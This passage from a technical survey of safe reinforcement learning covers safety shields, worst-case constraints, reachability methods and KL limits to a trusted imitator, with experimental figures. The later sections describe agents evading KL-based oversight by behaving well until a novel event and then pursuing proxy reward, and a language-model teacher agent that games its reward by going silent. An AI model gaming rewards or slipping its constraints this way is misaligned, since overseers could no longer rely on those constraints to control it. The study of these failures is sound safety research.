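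In the energy-grid example, a shield with a correct model would block the destructive action in the critical state. The probability of catastrophe $p$ would then be zero for every policy, including the learned policy that always tries to take that action, however often or late the critical state came up. Risk also wouldn't build up over a long deployment. This depends on the model containing every transition that can lead to catastrophe.

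The shield blocks an action only if the environment could then force a violation, so a policy that is already perfectly safe runs unchanged.

### When every action carries some risk

If every maintenance step on the grid has a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing a fatal fault, then no policy can rule out catastrophe, so $W$ is empty and no action passes the check.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the classical shield that allows only the actions with the lowest achievable risk. This version is still very strict, because it blocks any action that raises the risk above that minimum, even by one in a trillion. In one test, which involved crossing a slippery corridor beside a pit, the shield allowed only 2% of the choices made by an agent trained purely for reward.

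The usual remedy is to tolerate a small risk per action. Jansen and colleagues proposed such threshold shields in 2020. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simple form of them for TempestPy, a library that connects shields to standard training software. The risk of an action is

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{\min}(s'),$$

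where $V_{\min}(s')$ is the lowest probability of catastrophe that any policy can achieve from state $s'$. The shield allows the action if this risk is at most a chosen threshold, such as 5%. If no action passes, it allows the least risky ones. In the 2020 version, as Heck and colleagues describe it, the shield instead blocks actions that raise the lowest achievable risk by more than a set factor.

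But threshold shields don't limit the risk of a whole episode. Heck and colleagues show this with an agent that makes two choices, each between a safe action and a risky one. A risky action has a 10% chance of causing the bad outcome immediately. After both choices, the agent faces a further, unavoidable 10% risk. The total risk is 10% with no risky action, 19% with one and 27.1% with both.

Suppose the limit is 20% and the shield uses it as its threshold. The first risky action passes, because the agent could still play safe afterwards and keep the total risk at 19%. If nothing bad happens, the second risky action also passes, because the risk from then on is again 19%. Together the two actions exceed the limit, and over many steps the excess can be much larger, as with a stagewise chance constraint. A threshold of 15% would block both actions, although either one alone would be acceptable.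 To allow exactly one, the shield must track the risk the agent has already taken.

A threshold shield can also miss a late catastrophe if it computes risk over too few steps. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in an environment where the agent chooses between two roads and then follows one for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives more reward but is dangerous. When the shield computed risk over 75 steps or fewer, the agent's final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes. At 100 steps, this fell to 0.0%. In another environment, where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, extending the computation from 6 steps to 200 reduced unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5% but also cut the average reward from 24.6 to 1.2.

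### Why no shield can allow every acceptable policy

Heck and colleagues ask whether a better shield could limit the risk of a whole episode without blocking more than necessary. They call a shield safe if every shielded policy stays within the limit, and maximally permissive if it never changes a policy that was already within the limit. The classical shield has both properties when the limit is zero, but they prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments where no shield has both.

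The proof uses a coin flip that sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a safe action and a fatal one. The limit on the probability of disaster is 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms meets this limit, whichever room it is, but a policy that takes it in both always ends in disaster and so exceeds the limit.

Suppose the agent is in the heads room and chooses the fatal action. If the shield blocks it, it interferes with the acceptable policy that takes the fatal action only after heads. If the shield allows the action, it has to block the fatal action after tails to stay within the risk limit, which interferes with the acceptable policy that takes the fatal action only after tails. The shield can't avoid interfering with one of them because the risk limit covers all the paths an episode could take and the shield observes only one.

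The theorem does not rule out a safe shield, but it implies that such a shield must sometimes block acceptable policies. This matters less for catastrophe than it might seem. If the limit on the probability of catastrophe is one in a million, the blocked policies differ from the allowed ones mainly in how they use that one-in-a-million risk, and few designers would mind losing some of that freedom.

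### Three ways to share out the risk

Heck and colleagues propose shields that differ in how they treat the paths the agent didn't take. The optimistic shield counts the other paths as if the agent would behave as safely as possible on them. It keeps a running total of the extra risk taken so far, and allows a choice as long as

$$\sum_k \Pr(h_k)\,\big(Q_{\min}(s_k,d_k) - V_{\min}(s_k)\big) \;\le\; \delta - V_{\min}(s_0).$$

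Here $\delta$ is the limit, $h_k$ is the path up to step $k$, and $d_k$ gives the agent's action probabilities at that step. $Q_{\min}(s_k,d_k)$ is the lowest achievable risk after choosing according to $d_k$.

In the two-choice example, the right-hand side is $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$. The first risky action adds 0.09, so the shield allows it. The second would add $0.9 \times 0.09 = 0.081$ and bring the total to 0.171, so the shield blocks it. The overall risk is then 19%, as it should be. The optimistic shield never blocks an acceptable policy, but it can allow an unacceptable one, as it does in the coin-flip test. In each room the fatal action adds only $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$, which is within the limit, so the shield allows it in both rooms and disaster is certain.

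The pessimistic shield works as if the agent would behave as dangerously as possible on the other paths. It allows risky actions only after the agent has built up enough credit by taking safe actions. In the two-choice example, it blocks the first risky action, and the safe action taken instead adds enough credit to allow the second. After the coin flip, it blocks the fatal action in both rooms. It is always safe, but in the experiments it was about as strict as the classical shield.

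A saturated shield is safe, but allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. In the coin-flip example, a saturated shield could allow the fatal action only after heads, only after tails, or with probability at most 0.3 after heads and at most 0.7 after tails. Someone has to decide how to divide the permitted risk, much as engineers do when they allocate risk under chance constraints.

Heck and colleagues prove that saturated shields always exist and give a method for approaching one. The method starts from the classical shield, goes through a record of the agent's choices, and adds each choice to the allowed set if the most dangerous policy the shield would then permit is still within the limit. The record can come from old logs (offline) or from episodes just completed (online).

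The online version must wait until an episode ends to update. If it updated during an episode, it would approve the fatal action in whichever room the coin had chosen, because the record would not yet contain the same choice in the other room.

### How the shields performed

Heck and colleagues ran experiments in four environments: the slippery corridor, a power-management task and two drone-delivery tasks. In each, they tested an agent trained purely for reward, a more cautious agent and one that acted at random, each with three different limits. The table shows some of the results. In the last four columns, the first figure is the probability of reaching a bad state and the second is the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The threshold shield here limits how much an action may add to the lowest achievable risk.

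| Environment and agent | Limit | Risk without a shield | Classical | Threshold | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, reward-seeking | 10% | 12.5% | 0% / 2% | 0% / 2% | 10.0% / 20% | 10.0% / 20% |
| Power management, reward-seeking | 5% | 47.9% | 0% / 77% | 47.9% / 100% | 4.7% / 84% | 5.0% / 85% |
| Smaller drone task, reward-seeking | 20% | 24.0% | 0% / 21% | 24.0% / 100% | 16.0% / 54% | 20.0% / 66% |
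| Smaller drone task, random | 1% | 96.2% | 0% / 72% | 5.2% / 84% | 0% / 72% | 0% / 72% |
| Larger drone task, reward-seeking | 20% | 91.2% | 0% / 16% | 13.9% / 92% | 19.7% / 73% | 20.0% / 74% |

The threshold shield exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations. It often behaved either like the classical shield or like no shield at all. The online and offline shields stayed within the limit and were usually more permissive than the classical shield. In the last row, unusually, the threshold shield was both safe and more permissive, but nothing in its design ensured this.

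The shields were fast enough. Even the slowest online shield handled about 700 queries per second, and the largest environment had about 87,000 states. But Heck and colleagues gave every shield the exact model, and the risk limits ranged from 1% to 20%. Every environment also had a policy with no risk, so the experiments don't show how well the new shields work when some risk is unavoidable, which is when a strict classical shield fails.

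### Learning the model from data

Designers rarely know an environment's exact transition probabilities. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) sample each action in each state of a simulator many times and compute a confidence interval for each transition probability. The shield then has to keep the agent safe under every model that fits the intervals.

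Their shield gives the agent a risk budget $y$, initially the limit on the probability of a violation. At each step the agent chooses an action $a$ and also states how much budget $v(s')$ it wants to have in each possible next state $s'$. The shield allows the choice if

$$\mathbb{E}_{a,v}\Big[\max_{\mu}\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \mu}\big[v(s')\big]\Big] \le y,$$

where $\mu$ ranges over the next-state distributions that fit the intervals, and no $v(s')$ may be lower than an upper bound on the worst-case risk of the safest policy from $s'$.

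They prove that every policy the shield allows is safe under all these models. They also prove that, under further assumptions, some of the allowed policies earn essentially as much reward as any safe policy could. This is compatible with Heck and colleagues' theorem, probably because the agent has to declare in advance how it will divide its risk. In the coin-flip example, it would have to assign its whole risk budget to heads or to tails before the flip.

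In the real environment, the probability of a violation is guaranteed to stay within the limit if the intervals contain the true probabilities, which they did with 95% confidence in the experiments. The designers also have to know which transitions are possible, or assume a minimum probability for every transition that exists. Otherwise, no amount of data can show that an unseen transition is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues took at most 20,000 samples of each action in each state. Even if all 20,000 led to the same next state, and the whole 5% error allowance went to that one action, the samples would rule out only unseen transitions with a probability above about one in 5,400.

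In tests on media streaming, a gridworld and Pacman, the robust shields met their safety targets, while shields built from single estimates often missed theirs when data were scarce. With too little data, the intervals for a slippery version of Pacman were so wide that no robust shield could meet the target. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so the proof is much stronger evidence of safety than the test results.

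Sampling every action is safe in a simulator, but on a real grid it would mean taking actions that destroy the grid. Brorholt and colleagues avoid a separate sampling phase. They assume that the possible transitions are known and estimate their probabilities from the agent's own experience as it trains. Every 1,000 episodes, they compute a new threshold shield from the updated estimates.

The shield can't distinguish a dangerous action from one the agent hasn't tried often enough. To keep the shield from blocking exploration indefinitely, the method lets the agent take a random action in 5% of steps, even if the shield forbids it. The method therefore can't guarantee safety during training.

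With a 5% threshold, the final policies were unsafe in 0.0% to 4.5% of episodes in four environments and in 8.3% in the fifth, an aircraft collision-avoidance task. The other aircraft in this task moved at random, so learning its behaviour took more data. Updating the shield every 250 episodes raised the share of unsafe episodes in this task to 12.9%.

### Replacing the model with a learned critic

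*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) describes a shield that does not need a model of the environment. The algorithm, ProSh, gives the agent a cost budget and trains a backup critic, a network that estimates the lowest expected future cost achievable after each action. If the agent's policy would exceed the budget by the critic's estimates, the shield shifts probability to the action with the lowest estimated cost.

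If the initial budget $x_0$ is at least the critic's estimate of the lowest achievable cost, then the expected discounted cost of the shielded policy is at most

$$x_0 + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c},$$

where $\Delta$ is the critic's largest error in any state and action. With a discount factor $\gamma_c$ of 0.99, the second term is $200\Delta$. To keep it below 0.001, the critic's error has to be below 0.000005 everywhere, including in states that it has hardly ever seen. If entering the grid's catastrophic state costs 1, a critic that has never observed the destructive action might give it an expected cost of zero, when the true value is 1. The bound then allows an excess of 200, which is no protection at all. And even a perfect critic would guarantee only a limit on an expected discounted cost.

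ProSh did better in practice than this bound suggests. Its average cost stayed within the budget throughout training on simulated running and hopping tasks, and after a short initial period on two tasks that involved driving in a circle. On a task with scattered hazards, its average cost approached the budget without exceeding it, but ProSh earned less reward than CPO.

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, shield options, which are whole sequences of actions such as driving to the next intersection. The designer supplies rules for judging whether a single action is safe, and a critic learns to estimate the probability that an entire option will be safe. The shield multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each option by this estimate, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

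Multiplying each option's probability by the critic's estimate that it is safe makes dangerous options less likely but doesn't necessarily block them. Suppose the unshielded agent chooses a dangerous option 99% of the time, and the critic correctly gives that option a 1% chance of being safe. If the only alternative is perfectly safe, the shielded agent still chooses the dangerous option about half the time. Ascari and colleagues prove that the probability the critic tries to learn is well defined if options have a maximum length, but this doesn't guarantee that the agent is safe.

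They tested the method in a simulated city where the agent had to avoid pedestrians, with correct rules and noise-free sensors. On the larger map, a critic that learned during training reduced violations by 83% compared with a Lagrangian method. On a smaller map, where the agent sometimes repeated its previous action by accident, violations fell by 75% compared with a shield that checked only one step ahead. Training the critic beforehand raised that reduction to 98%.

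## The case for bounds at every state

A classical shield checks each state separately, so it protects a state that comes up once in a million episodes just as well as one that comes up in every episode. The argument for a worst-state bound is that any guarantee against catastrophe should do the same. Visit counts help predict average harm, but not what the agent would do once it reached a dangerous state.

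In the energy-grid example, the learned policy meets a limit of 0.01 on the mean KL divergence but fails if the same limit applies at every state. But a policy could meet the limit at every state and still take the destructive action in about 0.1% of its visits to the critical state, nearly 100,000 times as often as the reference policy. Limiting the divergence at every state instead of on average doesn't help much if the divergence is a poor measure of danger.

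### Four kinds of worst case

People use "worst case" for at least four different things:

- The worst state: the limit must hold in every state of a given set, however rarely the agent visits it.
- The worst moment: the most dangerous step of an episode decides whether the episode is acceptable, and a total over steps does not.
- The worst outcome of chance: the limit must hold for every random outcome with a positive probability. Mathematicians say that such a constraint holds almost surely, or with probability one.
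- The worst model: the limit must hold in every environment the designer considers possible, or against every disturbance up to a given strength.

A method can take the worst case in one respect and an average in another. For instance, training against the worst plausible reward function still averages over episodes. Control theorists often combine several worst cases. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses a single equation in which a disturbance maximizes the violation, the controller minimizes it, and a maximum accounts for violations at the current step.

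### Keeping every episode within its budget

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, require every episode to stay within its cost budget $d$, where a CMDP requires this only of the average. Landing a plane safely with a probability of 0.99, they point out, may not be good enough. Their method adds the remaining budget $z_t$ to the state and updates it at each step:

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma_c}, \qquad z_0 = d.$$

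Without discounting, this subtracts each cost from the budget. With discounting, it also divides by $\gamma_c$ to convert the remaining budget into the next step's units. Costs are never negative, so an agent that has exceeded its budget can't recover, and the constraint amounts to $z_t \ge 0$ at every step. One can then replace the constraint with an infinite task cost whenever $z_t$ is negative. This leaves an ordinary problem that any reinforcement learning algorithm can work on, in which the agent observes its remaining budget.

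Infinite costs are awkward in training, so Sootla and colleagues replace them with a finite penalty $n$. They prove that the optimal values approach those of the original problem as $n$ grows. Any finite $n$ gives only an approximation, so an agent may accept a small risk of exceeding its budget if the reward is large enough.

Even a strict budget can permit catastrophe if it is positive and also covers minor harms. A separate budget of 0.001 for catastrophe doesn't fix this if costs are discounted. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, an unspent budget grows by about 1% per step and exceeds 1 by step 688. From then on, the constraint permits even a catastrophe that is certain to happen. A budget of exactly zero avoids both problems.

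### States from which the agent can stay safe

To meet a zero budget, the agent has to stay in the viability kernel, the set of states from which it can still avoid failure forever. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) use the kernel in *Safe Value Functions* to work out when a simple penalty for failure is enough.

The discounted risk of a policy in a deterministic system is $\gamma^{t_f}$ if the policy fails at step $t_f$, and zero if it never fails. Discounting can make the risk of a policy that fails tiny but never zero, so a policy is safe exactly when its discounted risk is zero.

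They then prove that with any large enough finite penalty, the optimal policies are safe from every state in the kernel and earn the most reward any safe policy could. To see why a finite penalty can be enough, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and an agent that leaves the kernel always fails within 500 steps. Leaving can gain at most 100 in discounted reward. Discounting multiplies the penalty by at least $0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066$, so any penalty above about 15,200 makes leaving worse than staying.

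This argument depends on failure being certain once the agent leaves. If an action instead has a one-in-a-million chance of causing failure at once, a penalty of 15,200 reduces its expected value by only about 0.015, and the agent would take it for an extra reward of 0.02. Massiani and colleagues also say that designers often can't compute the smallest sufficient penalty, and that an arbitrarily large one may make the agent explore poorly.

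### Values that track the worst moment

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, replaces the sum of costs with the minimum safety margin over time. The designer chooses a margin $g(s)$ that is negative in failure states and positive elsewhere. For a drone, it could be the distance from the nearest obstacle minus 0.1 m. A path with margins 3, 1, −0.5 and 2 is unsafe because the smallest margin is negative, even though the average is positive.

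In the robust version, the agent plays against a disturbance, such as wind up to a stated speed, that always does the most harmful thing it can. The value of a state is the best worst margin that the agent can secure:

$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_{\text{disturbance}} \min_{0 \le t \le T} g(s_t).$$

The agent can stay safe for $T$ steps under any disturbance in the stated set if this value isn't negative. The guarantee doesn't cover disturbances outside that set.

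Learning algorithms usually need a discount factor here too. They update each state's value from the values of the states that follow, and *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (2018) explains that the undiscounted update isn't a contraction. A contraction shrinks the difference between any two guesses at the values by at least a fixed factor, so repeated updates lead to the same answer from any starting guess.

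*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) puts the discount inside the minimum:

$$V_\gamma(s) = \max_\pi \min_{\text{disturbance}} \min_{0 \le t \le T} \gamma^t g(s_t).$$

Discounting multiplies a margin by a positive number, which can't change its sign. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a catastrophe at step 500 with a margin of −1 contributes −0.0066, which is still negative. The set of safe states is therefore the same for every discount factor above zero. With a discounted sum of costs, the same catastrophe adds 0.0066 to the total, and the policy passes if the budget is 0.01.

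*Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (Li, Gong and Herbert, 2026) proves a similar result for a harder task, in which a deterministic system must reach a target without entering an unsafe state, whatever the disturbance. For every positive discount rate, the sign of the paper's value function identifies exactly the states from which the system can do this. The guarantee ends once the system reaches the target, so the paper adds a second method that also keeps it there safely.

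Discounting is harmless here because the value is compared with zero. Massiani and colleagues' discounted risk is a sum, and it also identifies safe policies exactly when the limit is zero. If a designer tolerated values down to −0.01 in the reachability problem, policies with late catastrophes would pass there as well.

The formula matters too. *λ-Reachability* (2026) describes another common version, which for a fixed policy in a deterministic system is

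$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma \min\{g(s),\, V(s')\},$$

where $s'$ is the next state and a positive value again means safe. Suppose the margin is 1 until an unavoidable catastrophe with a margin of −1. The value $k$ steps beforehand is $1 - 2\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that is positive whenever the catastrophe is 69 or more steps away, so a doomed state looks safe. The error disappears only as $\gamma$ approaches 1. One can read $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues, which explains the mistake, since an episode that ends early never gets to the catastrophe.

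For tasks with a target to reach, *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) finds that its discounting errs on the side of caution. This is probably because an episode that ends before reaching its target counts as a failure.

Randomness creates a different problem. In the version for random dynamics in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the equation takes an average over possible next states. Suppose the margin in the grid example is −1 in the catastrophic state and 1 elsewhere, with no discounting. Under the learned policy, the critical state has a value of −1, because catastrophe follows for certain. Before that point, the agent has a 10% chance of reaching the critical state and a 90% chance of avoiding it, so the value is

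$$0.1 \times (-1) + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.8.$$

The policy looks safe at the start even though it destroys the grid in a tenth of episodes, because safe outcomes offset the catastrophe in the average. This offsetting can't happen if the cost is never negative and the budget is zero. Replacing the average with the worst possible next state restores the strict guarantee, and a classical shield finds its safe set this way.

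### What state-wise policy optimization delivers

Reachability methods often need a model of the environment. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, set out to limit the cost of every step without one. A separate constraint for each step would be expensive, since the computation grows nearly with the cube of the episode length. Their algorithm, SCPO, limits the highest cost in the episode instead. It adds the highest cost so far, $M_t$, to the state and charges the agent only for exceeding it:

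$$D_t = \max\{c_t - M_t,\, 0\}.$$

If the costs are 0, 2, 1, 5 and 3, the charges are 0, 2, 0, 3 and 0, which add up to the maximum of 5. Writing the maximum as a sum makes it possible to adapt the theory behind CPO. Many small violations can't add up to a large one, and a late violation counts as much as an early one.

However, SCPO limits only the expected maximum cost. In the grid example, with a cost of 1 for catastrophe and 0 otherwise, the expected maximum is $p$, so the limit is the same as one on an undiscounted cost incurred on first entry. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that violations remain possible in deployment.

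Their proof also has the same weakness as CPO's. To allow for the change in policy at each update, it adds a correction of

$$2(H+1)\,\varepsilon_D\sqrt{\delta/2},$$

where $H$ is the episode length, $\delta$ is the limit on mean KL and $\varepsilon_D$ is the largest effect that the new policy's choice of action in any one state has on the expected future charges. With 1,000 steps and a KL limit of 0.02, this is about $200\,\varepsilon_D$. For the grid's destructive action, $\varepsilon_D$ is about 1, so the bound is uninformative. On one robot task, the estimated bound stayed within about 0.001 of the true value, but training estimates such quantities from sampled states, which would rarely include a rare critical state.

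A follow-up by Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, aims for high probability instead of an expectation. Their algorithm, ASCPO, requires the mean of the episode's highest cost plus $k$ times its variance to be at most the limit $w$. By a form of the inequality behind Canary, the highest cost is then within the limit with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1}{k^2\psi + 1},$$

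where $\psi$ is the smallest variance that any policy has.

This works poorly for rare events. For a yes-or-no catastrophe with small probability $p$, the variance is close to $p$. With $k = 7$, the value used in the experiments, the condition becomes roughly $8p \le w$, which is an expected-cost limit eight times stricter. This does limit $p$, but the stated confidence is almost useless. If any available policy has a $p$ of one in a million, the formula guarantees compliance in only about 0.005% of episodes.

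ASCPO is meant to enforce limits at every state, and its theory also requires maxima over all states to bound how much the variance can change in one update. Zhao and colleagues replaced one maximum with an average over states, which they found gave better and more stable results, and set another by hand because estimates of it were unreliable. They cite TRPO as a precedent for the averaging, because it had replaced the maximum KL with an average nine years earlier.

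Both algorithms still did well in experiments. The first paper used 14 main tasks in an extended version of Safety Gym, in which robots had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards or pillars. All the safe-learning methods had a cost limit of zero. SCPO came close to zero cost on the tasks the paper highlights, while CPO and the Lagrangian methods did not. On an additional humanoid task, SCPO had the lowest cost per step but a higher cost per episode than several other methods, because it took longer routes around the hazards.

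The second paper compared 12 algorithms on 19 tasks, after six million training steps each. The table shows the average cost per episode on seven of the tasks.

| Robot and obstacles | TRPO, no constraint | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | SCPO | ASCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, 8 hazards | 0.622 | 0.453 | 0.196 | 0.092 | 0.041 |
| Point, 8 pillars | 2.358 | 0.596 | 0.845 | 3.256 | 0.434 |
| Swimmer, 1 hazard | 0.091 | 0.081 | 0.091 | 0.089 | 0.000 |
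| Swimmer, 8 hazards | 0.775 | 0.698 | 0.811 | 1.009 | 0.763 |
| Drone, 8 hazards | 0.231 | 0.195 | 0.102 | 0.073 | 0.013 |
| Ant, 8 hazards | 0.404 | 0.364 | 0.328 | 0.298 | 0.201 |
| Walker, 8 hazards | 0.422 | 0.323 | 0.322 | 0.276 | 0.194 |

ASCPO had the lowest cost of these five methods on six of the seven tasks. It gave up almost no reward, since rewards for all 35 combinations of method and task fell between 2.33 and 2.49. But it met the cost limit of zero on only one task, and its cost for the swimmer with eight hazards was barely lower than that of unconstrained training. Among the pillars, SCPO had a higher cost than unconstrained training.

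These are average costs, so they don't test the high-probability claim. Zhao and colleagues also examined the distribution of episode costs for four robots, using 30,000 steps from each of three runs. ASCPO had the lowest mean and kept the highest costs down. This is encouraging for ordinary violations, but the sample is too small to reveal a one-in-a-million failure.

### When no policy is permitted

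A strict worst-case constraint may leave the agent with no permitted policy. This happens to a classical shield when every maintenance step on the grid could cause a fatal fault. In Sauté RL's original problem, every policy would then have an infinite expected cost, so a careful policy would score no better than a reckless one. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) gives a simpler case where the limit on a step's cost is 0.1 and every available action has a cost of 0.5.

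One reply is to require safety only in states that the agent can reach from an acceptable start. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) do this in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* for robots with known, deterministic dynamics. Because computing the whole set of safe states quickly becomes impractical as the number of state dimensions grows, they start with a small region where a simple controller provably keeps the robot safe, and train a backup policy to bring the robot back to it. While the robot runs, the system simulates the backup policy from the current state and changes the robot's action as little as possible to keep a safe return available.

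The backup policy doesn't need its own proof, since a bad one only shrinks the set of states the guarantee covers. In tests on lane keeping and a looping manoeuvre with a 10-dimensional quadrotor, the method was always safe and outperformed every method it was compared with. It leaves doomed states out of the requirement without giving rare states less weight. But it can't help with the grid's random faults, which can happen in any state.

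Another option is to give the agent a way to stop. The algorithm of Wachi and colleagues estimates how unsafe each action is, with an error margin, and permits the action only if the estimate plus the margin is within the limit. If no action qualifies, the agent makes an emergency stop, returns to the start, and receives a penalty for having reached that state. They report no violations on gridworld and Safety Gym tasks, even during training. The method requires that stopping be safe, which it isn't for a plane in mid-air, and they note that human intervention can be too expensive in hazardous surroundings.

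Their guarantee also allows a stated probability of failure, $\delta$, which is the probability that the error margins are wrong for at least one state and action. If the margins are right, no episode violates the limit, so a $\delta$ of 1% doesn't build up over a million episodes as a 1% risk in each episode would. But if the margins are wrong, many episodes could violate the limit.

That $\delta$ covers only ignorance about costs. The grid also has random faults, so the designer has to accept some probability of catastrophe per episode, which turns the requirement into a chance constraint. A one-in-a-trillion risk at each of 1,000 steps adds up to about one in a billion. A limit of one in a million would easily allow careful policies and still rule out the learned policy.

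## Whether the danger can be specified in advance

Shields, chance constraints and state bounds all need a set of catastrophic states, and usually a model or simulator of the environment. Designers have to supply these before the agent acts, and may overlook a danger. A limit on divergence from a trusted reference policy needs neither. But it protects against catastrophe only if the reference policy rarely causes one, because the bound on the agent's probability of catastrophe $p$ depends on the reference policy's probability $q$.

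The grid example assumed that the reference policy takes the destructive action once in 100 million visits to the critical state. One episode in ten reaches that state, so $q$ is one in a billion. In practice, the reference policy is often a network trained to imitate people, and $q$ is then the network's probability of catastrophe, which can be much higher than that of the people it imitates. Cohen and colleagues argue that this difference can remove most of the constraint's protection.

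### Why an imitator can't rule things out

Suppose a human operator has faced the grid's critical state 1,000 times and has never taken the destructive action. These records are consistent with an operator who would never take it and with one who would take it once in 10,000 times. A Bayesian imitator, which weighs every explanation by how well it fits the data, must give weight to both. If it starts with every probability of the operator taking the action equally likely, it assigns the action a probability of 1 in 1,002 on the next occasion. It would need about 100 million safe demonstrations in that state to lower this probability to $10^{-8}$.

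The imitator would rarely destroy the grid. But an agent that gains proxy reward from the destructive action could take it on every visit to the critical state at a KL of only $\log 1{,}002 \approx 6.9$ nats per visit, compared with 18.4 in the original example.

One might hope that if the imitator is close to the people and the agent is close to the imitator, the agent must be close to the people. KL divergence doesn't guarantee this, because it has no triangle inequality. Let $\tau$ be the trusted human policy, $\beta$ the imitator and $\pi$ the agent. Cohen and colleagues prove that for any $\varepsilon > 0$, all of the following can hold at once:

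$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta) \le \varepsilon, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\beta) \le \varepsilon, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau) = \infty.$$

For instance, suppose the people never take a particular action, while the imitator and the agent both take it 0.5% of the time. Then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)$ is zero and $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\beta)$ is about 0.005, but $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$ is infinite.

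Demonstrations don't reveal the divergence that matters here either. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) points out that without access to the expert's policy, one can't calculate the KL from the agent to the expert. One can estimate the KL from the expert to the agent, but in this example that is also just 0.005.

### Waiting for something new

Cohen and colleagues' Theorem 1 concerns an idealized imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian prediction, over every computable model of the demonstrator. A program of $\ell$ bits gets a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$, which favors simple models. The imitator's prediction $\xi$ is the average of the models' predictions, weighted by each model's probability given the data so far.

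Suppose an event $E$ happens for the first time, and let $v$ be any value below the best expected proxy utility that an agent could achieve from then on. The theorem states that some policy achieves more than $v$ while staying close to the imitator. By the argument in its proof, the total KL is less than $\Delta \log 2$ nats, where

$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h)) + d.$$

$K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, $U$ is the proxy utility function and $\xi(h)$ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant $d$ covers the code for a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. (The printed theorem has $\Delta/\log 2$, a looser bound.)

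The proof pairs each model of the demonstrator with a twin that behaves identically until $E$ happens and then pursues the proxy utility. The twin's program is at most $\Delta$ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's. Both models give the same probability to all data from before $E$, so this ratio still holds when $E$ happens. The twins together then have at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight, and they all predict the same optimizing behavior. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of optimizing actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the optimizer gives it, which limits the KL divergence to $\Delta\log 2$.

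This argument holds however safely the demonstrators behaved. More training data helps only because more of the simple events have already occurred, so the next new event takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An agent could copy the imitator exactly until, say, its trillionth step, keeping the KL at zero, and then use its whole KL budget to pursue the proxy.

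How much this matters depends on $\Delta$. A limit of 20 nats corresponds to about 29 bits, and even a compact search program probably needs hundreds. If it needs 500 bits, the bound is about 347 nats, so the theorem doesn't show that a limit of 20 nats would fail. But a limit of 0.01 nats per step allows 347 nats after about 34,700 steps, and an agent may run for much longer than that. The theorem also assumes an imitator that no computer can run, and its result is worrying only if near-maximal proxy utility is dangerous.

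### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues tested whether real networks have a similar weakness by training an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, played the student and also served as the reference policy. The agent's reward was the positivity of the student's replies, as scored by a second model. Each episode lasted 256 tokens, and the agent's network had a built-in limit of either 10 or 20 nats on total KL.

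With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the scoring model gave empty replies a neutral reward of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the episode. With 10 nats, it was silent only some of the time. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, since Mixtral readily continues a pattern of silence once it has started. GPT-3.5 judged the untrained model's conversations better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons, and better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%.

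A policy that always does something the reference policy does once in 22,000 episodes has a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the reference. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence in even one in 22,000 human conversations. If they are right, the 10-nat agent was within 10 nats of the imitator but more than 10 nats from the people the imitator copied.

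They then doubled the episode length without changing the total KL budget, which halved the permitted KL per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. This supports their advice to think about total KL instead of KL per token.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is a simple behavior, but its simplicity doesn't come from maximizing reward, so the result doesn't test whether near-optimal policies generally have short descriptions. A silent teacher is also not a catastrophe, and Mixtral, released in December 2023, is far weaker than current models.

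### A more pessimistic imitator

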